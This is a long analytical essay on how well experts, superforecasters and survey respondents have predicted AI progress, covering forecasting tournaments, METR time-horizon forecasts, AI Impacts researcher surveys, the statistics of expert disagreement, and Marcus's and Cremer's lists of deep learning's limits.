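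Taking the median of participants' forecasts on each question improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than the no-change formula, and no evidence that they were more accurate than the trend. A median helps because people's errors partly cancel when some guess too high and others too low. It could help little on the AI questions, where both groups tended to err in the same direction.

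The institute had also hoped to learn whose views of humanity's long-run prospects deserve more trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of argument hardly changed either group's views. Short-run accuracy did not settle the matter, because its correlations with people's estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. Perhaps skill at predicting the next three years has no bearing on judgement about the next eighty. But the 38 short-run questions, many of which had nearly certain answers, may also measure skill too roughly to reveal a link. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

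### What a low probability proves

The superforecasters' 9.7% does not by itself show that they were overconfident, because someone who is very unsure will also give a low probability to whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 has no idea where the best MATH score will stand three years later, and thinks it equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%. If the organisers divide that range into ten bands of five points, she will give each band 10%, including the one that turns out to be correct.

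The institute's summary reports its probabilities without the width of the outcomes they refer to. For the three language tests, we would need to know where the result fell within each person's range to distinguish this forecaster from one who was confidently wrong. The low probability given to the Olympiad result is harder to excuse. An early date lies at one end of the scale, so a forecaster who gives 2.3% to gold in July 2025 is giving nearly all the remaining probability to later dates.

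Nor are these four separate surprises. Suppose, to make the case against the forecasters as strong as possible, that each figure was the chance of a result at least as good as the one observed. If the questions were independent, the chance of all four happening would be the product of the probabilities:

Superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 32,000

Domain experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.002, or about 1 in 500

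A record like the first would count heavily against the forecasters, but the same general improvement in language models helped with all four tasks. If the four outcomes had been as closely linked as possible, all of them would have happened whenever the least likely one did. The chance of that was 2.3% (1 in 43) on the superforecasters' numbers and 8.6% (1 in 12) on the experts'. The right figure lies somewhere between these extremes, but nobody knows where. A 1-in-12 surprise is fairly common, and even a 1-in-43 surprise counts only mildly against the superforecasters, because the resolved questions included other indicators of AI progress.

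The comparison between the two groups is more reliable. The experts put more probability on the same outcomes, however wide those outcomes were, so they forecast these four results better.

Forecasters had underestimated AI's scores before the tournament. In a contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021, forecasters predicted that the best score on the MATH benchmark in mid-2022 would be about 13%, but it was 50.3%. The contest's website limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made some look surer than they were. In Steinhardt's own forecasts for the following year, the results fell near the middle of his range.

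Other forecasters then overestimated progress on the same test. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* collected forecasts from users of that public forecasting site. Their median for 2023 was 76.3%, and they put half their probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The best score was 69.6%, just below that range. Calibrated forecasters should miss such a range half the time, so this miss isn't evidence of poor calibration, but it does show that people can be too optimistic about a test on which earlier forecasts were too low. By the start of 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). The site's final median for that date was 95.05%, but users could submit forecasts until the last day, so getting this close took little foresight.

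### Forecasts from a standing panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025 it asked them about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. Because the forecasts were for the best score, the results for 2026 and 2030 can't be lower than that.

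The experts' forecast of a 14% score was clearly too low, but it is less clear that they were as wrong about what the models could do, because the test is tiny. A comment under the institute's article points out that the set contained 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the problems that some model could already solve.

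The record score could also be partly luck. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would still get at least five out of 15 right about one time in twenty. The record goes to the best of many models, and the test's problems change over time, so there are many chances for a lucky score. This makes one result weaker evidence of a general failure to foresee progress, though the experts might have allowed for luck too, since they knew they were forecasting a record. Some panel members forecast much higher scores, with the top quarter of superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

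A later survey collected forecasts of the "time horizon", a measure devised by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

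The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, which had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts had expected the record to take about eight months to grow by a factor of 2.3, but it grew by a factor of 2.1 in less than three weeks.

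That does not yet make their forecast wrong. If no model had improved on Mythos by December, the median expert's forecast would have been off by only 18 minutes. Records of this kind also stay flat between measurements and then jump, so any forecast looks worse just after a jump. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did, but they are not always the more cautious group. On this panel, the median superforecaster expected a model to manage tasks of eight hours or more at 80% success in 2028, while the median expert expected it in 2030.

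### Predictions that ran ahead of events

In notes that Hadshar quotes, some members of one tournament team defended late dates for AGI. They argued that the idea was about 75 years old and that many optimistic predictions in that time had failed to allow for the difficulties.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made two of the best-known forecasts of AI progress. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. This came true about thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work that a man can do. More than forty years after that deadline, there is still plenty of work they cannot do. Simon attached no probabilities to these claims, so there is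 no way to measure how overconfident he was.

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Nearly ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's remark. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

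His defence usefully separates finding a tumour on a scan from the rest of a radiologist's job, which includes advising other doctors and deciding which scan to take. A program may match a radiologist at the first without being able to do the rest. Hinton knew a great deal about how well programs could read scans, but his advice to stop training radiologists also depended on whether programs could do the rest of the job, and he had no special knowledge of that.

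*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial METR published in 2025, found that programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

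The experts who did not take part were off by nearly 60 percentage points, more than the developers were, and each group predicted on average that AI would save time when it actually slowed the developers down. The developers' later estimate is more troubling, because they had done the work themselves and still put the saving at 20%. Direct experience hardly corrected them, presumably because people cannot observe themselves doing the same task without AI.

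A trial of sixteen developers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025 is a narrow basis for general claims, and its result is now dated. In February 2026, METR described a follow-up with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no saving. METR thought the true saving was larger, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably removed some of the tasks on which AI helped most. The experts of 2025 may therefore have been right about the direction of change but wrong about its timing, as Hinton said he had been.

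*2025 in AI predictions*, one of a yearly series, grades short-term predictions for 2025 made since 2023 and finds that most of them also overestimated AI's abilities. These predictions may not be representative, because people who expect something impressive soon are more likely to publish a prediction than people who expect an ordinary year.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes AI systems that take over AI research and rapidly become much more capable than people. It drew far more attention than most such predictions. In early 2026 its authors judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that progress on measurable quantities had been roughly 65% as fast as they had described. For example, the scenario predicted that agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models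 fix bugs in real software, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%.

In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, an essay on LessWrong, one of the scenario's authors says that it was roughly their 80th percentile for speed. This means the author gave about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly, as they did. By that account, the 65% figure doesn't count against the author's calibration. It does matter to readers who took the story for the authors' best guess, which is an easy mistake to make when a vivid story has a year in its title.

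### Direction, size and width

A forecaster can tend to overestimate or underestimate progress, miss by a lot, or give too narrow a range, and can make any one of these errors without the others. A survey of forecasts for 2025 allows all three to be compared on the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, whom the AI Digest, a website about AI trends, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most said they had some experience in AI, but usually no more than five years. Half of all respondents expected HLMI, here meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. The last column of the table shows how often the outcome fell within the 80% ranges that some respondents added to their forecasts.

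| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result | Coverage of 80% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; expert level = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
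| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or technological advance as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecast was too low five times out of seven, though it was almost exact on two of the tests. Together with the tournament and the panel, this suggests that people who answer set questions about AI tests have more often expected too little than too much. Predictions that people volunteer have more often expected too much, at least among those that critics remember. Most of the questions set by organisers concern test scores, while Simon, Hinton and the experts in METR's trial were predicting what AI would do at work. Someone could underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate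 what it would do at work without contradiction. But revenue is a measure of use outside the laboratory, and the survey's respondents, who were more bullish than most people, guessed about half the real figure.

The size of the errors varied just as much. The median forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 points too low. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on it, which was a guess about company policy more than about AI. The revenue forecast had the largest proportional error. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, and the correct one for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents spoke of revenue doubling or tripling each year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

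A small error in the median can hide large errors in the individual forecasts. The median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right. But OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10% above it, so the combined median fell between them.

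In three other questions, respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models met the threshold for all three. The medians' Brier score is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, because the error on the 30% forecast outweighed the benefit of the two that leaned the right way. Three linked questions about one company are weak evidence of how well the respondents forecast in general.

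People who expected HLMI early did not predict 2025 more accurately than the others. Those who expected it after 2030 scored slightly higher on the five tests, but chance could easily explain the difference. As in the tournament, short-term accuracy did not show whose longer-term forecasts to trust.

These forecasters did surprisingly well at setting the width of their 80% ranges. Across the five tests combined, about 81% of the ranges contained the result, a much closer match than the students and IT professionals in McKenzie's study achieved. Coverage also had little to do with how accurate the median forecast was. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained the result even though the median was 7 points off, compared with only 76.5% for FrontierMath, where the median was nearly exact.

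There are several reasons to be cautious about the 81%. Only 35% to 39% of the people who answered each question gave usable ranges, and they may be more careful than the rest. Each test's hundred or more ranges were all compared with the same result, so the figure depends on only five outcomes. Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, and the coverage may be based on the older number. Sensible ranges were also easier to choose because most test scores have a floor and a ceiling and the survey gave the current value.

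For revenue, which has no ceiling, the share of 80% ranges that contained the result fell to 57.7%. For revenue and public concern together, it was about 65%. The ranges were clearly too narrow, though this is based on only two questions. The same forecasters were too confident about what would happen in the wider world, while their confidence about test scores was about right.

There is little other evidence on whether forecasters make their ranges wide enough. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% ranges for quantities such as the value of the leading AI companies in 2027 and 2030. It was too early to score the answers, but he judged from their spread that the readers were probably overconfident. A 2016 survey of AI researchers did better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts one failure among the survey's 90% ranges by 2023, because AI had still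 not beaten people at the video game Angry Birds.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave their widest ranges for the arrival of an advanced AI system that could, among other things, pass for human through two hours of hostile questioning. Superforecasters gave a median of 2060 and a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. A system that met the conditions in 2034 would fall outside even this 85-year range.

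## Inconsistent answers and disagreement as signs of ignorance

Forecasts of AGI cannot yet be scored for accuracy, so the main check on them is whether they are consistent. Researchers may give different dates when only the wording of a question changes, abandon a date within a year, or disagree widely with colleagues who know the same facts. These conflicts limit how accurate the group's forecasts can be.

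### Four surveys of AI researchers

Most of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times under Katja Grace. Her team writes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions that year were identical to those in earlier rounds.

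Two of the questions are about when AI will overtake people altogether. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, uses HLMI as the AI Digest's survey does, to mean unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines "full automation of labor" the same way, but for every occupation instead of every task. Both questions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both are about what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

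| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the fourth survey. AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026, more than eighteen months after collecting the answers. The team received 2,052 replies and removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

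Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fits a smooth curve to them. The published date is the year in which the average of all the curves reaches 50%, which is not what a typical respondent wrote down. If half the researchers were certain of HLMI by 2035 and the other half were certain that it would never come, the average would reach 50% in 2035, although nobody had given a probability of 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. Small changes to code and data cleaning moved the 2022 survey's date from 2059, as the team first reported it, to 2060.

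The low response rates are less worrying than they look, at least for 2023. The team paid people $50 to take part, told them little about the content beforehand, and later compared random samples of those who answered and those who did not. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to answer. But neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on forecasts of HLMI. The survey's coverage of employees at the leading AI companies is a bigger concern. Portfolio reports that the team thinks these people are probably underrepresented in the latest round, because their employers publish less and less at the venues the team samples from.

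### Two dates for almost the same event

An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Yet in every round of the survey, researchers have predicted that machines will reach the second milestone at least 56 years after the first. A random subset of respondents answered each question, so few if any individuals gave contradictory answers. But random groups of this size should hold much the same views, so the people who answered 2047 for tasks would probably have answered something near 2116 if asked about occupations.

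Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after several others, in which respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and named an occupation that they thought would be among the last. The largest group of occupations they named was in computing and mathematics, their own field. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some people may have pictured physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

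If any of these explanations is right, part of the gap is a misunderstanding and not a contradiction. The forecasts are still hard to use, because a reader who quotes 2047 usually doesn't know which assumptions went into it. Even specialists confuse the definitions. Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but they describe HLMI as machines that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is the definition from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. That definition is much easier to meet, and would make the gap look far more reasonable than it is.

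The wording of a question affects forecasts even when the event is the same. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, while the other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34. The form of the question therefore changed the forecast more than the events between the 2022 and 2023 surveys did, which brought the date forward by 13 years. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the survey team gives them equal weight.

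Some answers were also impossible. In 2023, 206 of the 2,752 people who answered questions of this type gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, even though an event that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. The team discarded these answers. Some respondents may have misread the question, for example by dividing 100% among the three dates.

Wording doesn't always matter this much. When Grace and colleagues put three versions of a question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment to different respondents, the median answers were all 5% or 10%. Members of the public answered a similar question much less consistently. In a study by the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament, college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the organisers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates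 if they had first seen the odds of some other rare events.

### How the dates have moved

News can justify changing a forecast, and there was plenty between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. But a forecaster who makes full use of what she knows cannot expect her forecast to move in a particular direction. If she expects to name an earlier date next year, she should name it now. The forecast date for HLMI has moved earlier three times in a row, by one year, thirteen years and five years. That is too few revisions, especially with one so small, to show that researchers habitually react too slowly. Still, each year without HLMI rules out the earliest dates and should push the forecast slightly later, so moving it earlier requires news that researchers had not expected.

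The revisions also conflict with each other. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for all tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for all occupations moved 28 years later. It is hard to think of a discovery that would justify both changes. In 2023 and 2024, the two dates moved in the same direction. The wording stayed nearly the same from round to round, so these changes are better evidence that opinion shifted than any single date is of when HLMI will arrive.

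Each round mostly reaches different people, however, so the surveys don't show whether individual researchers changed their minds. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people in late 2019 who had answered in 2016. The group's forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but so few people took part that the change could be due to chance. A larger sample of researchers gave 2060 for a slightly easier target. Opinion thus seems to have been fairly stable in those years, although such a small panel could have hidden a real change. Stability is also not a sign of accuracy, since the steady forecasts before 2023 were too late if that year's large revision was justified.

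The surveys also cover smaller milestones, 39 of them in 2023, from folding laundry to solving a famous problem in mathematics. Forecasts for these are hard to score because the survey counts a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in less than a year if it chose to, so a forecast isn't necessarily wrong just because nobody has done the task yet. Some forecasts were still clearly wrong, either too late or too early. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and by most accounts ChatGPT could do so within months of its release in late 2022. They also expected superhuman play at Angry Birds by about 2019 and competent laundry folding by about 2022, but respondents in 2023 still placed both in the future.

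Grace and colleagues compared the more recent forecasts for 18 of the tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. Over the whole period, researchers came to expect AI to master most of these tasks later, but to achieve intelligence as a whole sooner. Some of the shift to later dates was unavoidable, because a task that was forecast for 2019 but not achieved by then can only be given a later date.

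The forecasts for mathematics also fit badly with the rest. In 2023 respondents gave even odds that AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. That date is three years later than the one by which they gave even odds that machines would surpass people at every task. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine could outdo every mathematician and still fail at a problem that none of them has solved. But a respondent who saw both dates together might well have wanted to change one.

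### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet

Scattered predictions from before these surveys seemed to show that expertise did not help people predict when human-level AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, analysed 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s. The predicted dates were spread over many decades, and more than a third of the predictors expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years from when they were writing. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts.

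Grace showed in 2016 that this last finding came from an error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their data didn't record who was an expert. Someone had apparently misread a column marking predictions that rested on expert authority, rather than on a model or an argument, as a list of experts. An expert who gave a detailed argument would therefore have been counted as a non-expert.

When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, the groups did differ. People working specifically on AGI expected it substantially sooner than other AI researchers did, and those researchers expected it sooner than most people outside the field. This removes the evidence that experts have nothing to add, but it doesn't show that they are right. People who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it, so the earlier dates may reflect who joins the field rather than what they learn there. The predicted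 dates are still widely spread after this correction.

### What disagreement proves

Suppose two experts have the same evidence on whether AGI will arrive by 2035, and one says 90% while the other says 10%. Whether or not it arrives, one will get a Brier score of 0.01 and the other 0.81 (lower is better), for an average of 0.41. If both had said 50%, the average would have been 0.25. So we can tell today, without knowing anything about AGI, that the two would score better on average if they both said they didn't know.

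The same holds for any number of experts and any set of probabilities:

Average Brier score = Brier score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

Here the average forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25. Each expert is 0.4 away from that average, which adds 0.4² = 0.16. This second term is a penalty that depends only on how much the experts disagree, so it is fixed before the outcome is known.

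But the penalty applies to the group, and an individual can escape it. If AGI arrives by 2035, the expert who said 90% will score far better than if she had said 50%. She needs a good reason to think that she is right rather than her colleague, and he presumably believes he has such a reason too. If neither can point to anything except the strength of their own conviction, at least one of them is showing overplacement.

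When two experts disagree, whether either has reasoned badly depends largely on whether they have the same evidence. Suppose they answer a long series of questions on which yes and no are equally likely, and each has a private test that is right nine times in ten. Each says 90% or 10%, as the test indicates, and each is perfectly calibrated. If the tests err independently, the experts will still contradict each other on 18% of the questions. Once they compare results, both should say 50% on those questions, and nearly 99% on the ones where they agree. Calibrated experts can therefore disagree this sharply, but they shouldn't do so often, and the disagreement should end once they compare evidence. If both always say 90% or 10%, they can contradict each other on at most one question in five, because one of them must be wrong each time, and each is wrong only one time in ten.

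AI researchers do not all have the same evidence. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier AI companies in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that AI might come to improve itself but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers may know of internal results that would persuade the academics. They may also have joined their companies because they already expected rapid progress, or have absorbed the views of the people around them. Interviews alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

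In other cases, a lack of evidence is not the main obstacle to agreement. Participants in the 2022 tournament had four months to exchange arguments and hardly changed their forecasts. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who begin with the same probabilities, reason by Bayes's rule and have full mutual knowledge of each other's current opinions cannot keep disagreeing, even if their evidence differs. So when disagreement persists, the two sides either began with different assumptions or are not giving each other's opinions the weight the theorem requires. Beginning with different assumptions is not a logical error, but when a forecast depends on an assumption that equally informed people reject, giving it a 90% probability hides how much is in doubt.

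Forecasts from formal models also vary widely. Among the models Grace and colleagues list, median dates for transformative or human-level AI range from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them in 2023 how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and only 10% said "a lot". These answers don't prove a mistake, because the phrases have no fixed meaning in years, but they are surprising given that individual forecasts were spread across the century.

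### When to widen a forecast

For quantities and dates, one can compare how unsure experts are with how much they disagree. Each expert's own range has a variance, which measures her uncertainty, and the experts' central estimates also have a variance, which measures their disagreement. If one pools all their forecasts with equal weight, the two add up:

Pooled variance = average variance within experts + variance between experts

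The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that individual experts' uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variance in the pooled forecast. The pooled variance is therefore about twice that of a typical expert, so the pooled standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4, times as large. For example, if a typical expert's forecast date for some event has a standard deviation of 10 years, and the experts' central dates also have a standard deviation of 10 years, the pooled forecast has a standard deviation of about 14 years.

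When experts disagree by as much as their stated uncertainty, that uncertainty is large enough, on average, only if the group's mean is exactly right. This is because the average of their squared errors equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance between their estimates. In the example, that variance is already 100, which is all that a standard deviation of 10 years allows for. If the mean is off by 10 years, the average squared error is 200, and the experts should have stated a standard deviation of about 14 years. If the mean is off by 20 years, they should have stated about 22, so experts can understate their uncertainty by more than the factor of 1.4.

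An expert should widen her forecast by about this much if her range reflects only her own doubts and she can't say why her estimate deserves more trust than a randomly chosen colleague's. She should then also move her central estimate to the group's, because otherwise the wider range would still be centered on a guess she has no special reason to prefer.

The factor does not apply to someone who has relevant evidence that the others lack, or who has already allowed for their opinions. Readers should not apply it to the dates from AI Impacts either, because averaging the respondents' curves has already mixed disagreement with uncertainty. When experts' errors partly cancel, the group's mean may deserve a narrower range than any one member's estimate. In the 2022 tournament, errors partly cancelled on many questions, but much less on those about AI. The even split also summarizes many questions,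 and the factor varies among them. It is close to 1 where experts nearly agree, and may be far above 1.4 where each is sure of a different answer.

### A question that made experts look unsure

Some apparent disagreement or doubt comes from how the question is asked. The institute gave its panel three long descriptions of the world in 2030, after slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one in 2030 as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as if the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. After readers objected, it corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose that scenario.

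A share of people and a probability can be very different things. Each of these three imaginary experts should answer 23%:

| Chance she gives to rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it does not | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| 0% | any | 23% | 23% |

The third is certain that progress will not be rapid. She merely expects almost a quarter of her colleagues to misjudge it, yet the original report would have counted her as an expert with serious doubts about the pace of AI. Some panelists probably missed the difference and answered the simpler question about their own probability, as at least one superforecaster has said he did. Nobody knows how many did this, so correcting the text could not establish what the 23% means.

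The institute asked experts to forecast the panel's votes because people may still dispute in 2030 which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the votes and score the forecasts against them. It also notes, fairly, that its main findings rest on other questions as well. It could have told the three cases apart by asking each expert for her own probability of rapid progress and then for the vote she expected, although only the second answer could be scored.

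## Lists of what AI lacks compared with later systems

Experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still list what current systems lack, and anyone can later check those lists against newer systems.

Judging an expert's list of what AI lacks takes more than checking which abilities AI has since acquired. Some gaps may not have been real when the expert named them. Others were real and have closed, but not in the way the expert expected. For example, someone who said in 2018 that machines would master grammar only if programmers built in the rules identified a real gap but was wrong about how it would close. A gap can also remain without slowing progress, because engineers find a way around it. A list can also be right about every item but omit the problem that later matters most.

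In the scores below, a gap is closed if AI systems from 2025 or 2026 can do what the expert said was missing about as well as a competent person. It is partly closed if they can do so only in some settings or senses, and open if they mostly cannot. An item is too vague to score if experts could not agree on what result would settle it.

### Marcus's limits of deep learning

Most current AI is based on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers of artificial neurons on large numbers of examples. In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) raised ten concerns about it and warned that it "may well be approaching a wall". *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, lists seven of them: deep learning needed a lot of data, had limited capacity, could not deal with hierarchical structure, struggled with open-ended inference, was not transparent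 enough, made poor use of prior knowledge and could not distinguish causation from correlation.

Some of these gaps were clearly real. Marcus describes an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen systems that answered questions about short passages. One system had correctly identified John Elway as the winning quarterback in a past Super Bowl. Jia and Liang then added irrelevant sentences to the passages, such as one about an invented quarterback in a different game. The systems' average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

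Current chatbots easily handle several examples that Marcus used to illustrate the limits of deep learning. He defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, and pointed out that a person who hears this definition once can immediately say whether she has any. Deep learning, he wrote, lacked a mechanism for learning abstractions from a definition in words. He also thought that a system could not work out who was leaving whom if it could not represent the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary". In an essay for Nautilus, he stood by his earlier judgement that deep learning would probably have trouble with abstract ideas such as "sibling".

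According to *Recent Advances in Deep Learning*, Marcus wanted researchers to explore unsupervised learning (learning from data that nobody has labelled), symbol manipulation, hybrids of the two approaches and ideas from psychology. Companies later made most of their progress in language by training much larger networks to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. This needs no labels, so it resembles his first suggestion, but it involved no built-in symbols. Marcus had granted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. Large but finite amounts of data took deep learning much further than one would expect of a method close to its limits.

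Like Simon, Marcus gave no probabilities that anyone could score. His list was more accurate about the systems of 2018 than about what deep learning could become.

### Cremer's interviews

Carla Zoe Cremer, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected a much broader list by interviewing 25 experts for half an hour to an hour each. More than half worked in machine learning or computer science, and the others included psychologists, philosophers, mathematicians and neuroscientists. She held the interviews in 2019 and early 2020, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that made many researchers take the effects of scale seriously.

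Cremer asked interviewees about the limits of deep learning as a route to HLMI. She defined HLMI as one or more algorithms that perform like average adults on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks, which is a much lower bar than the one in the AI Impacts surveys. Her questions included what deep learning would never be able to do, and whether interviewees saw limits that others seemed not to notice. She was looking for a variety of arguments, so her results do not show how many experts shared each concern.

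The interviewees named 40 limitations. Some are probably the same problem under different names, because Cremer kept each expert's own terms. All the interviewees thought deep learning was useful, but they disagreed about how many of the limitations were serious and what it would take to overcome them. The more optimistic interviewees expected larger networks with more data to develop new skills, perhaps including reasoning and planning. They thought it plausible that researchers had already made all the fundamental discoveries. The more pessimistic interviewees thought that essential insights were missing and that scaling up would be infeasible or wasteful.

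Cremer traced much of the disagreement to five open questions, which she chose because both sides cited them in support of opposite conclusions:

- Do neural networks form abstract representations effectively?
- Does their ability to handle new data justify optimism?
- Can deep learning build compact models of what causes what, and does it need to?
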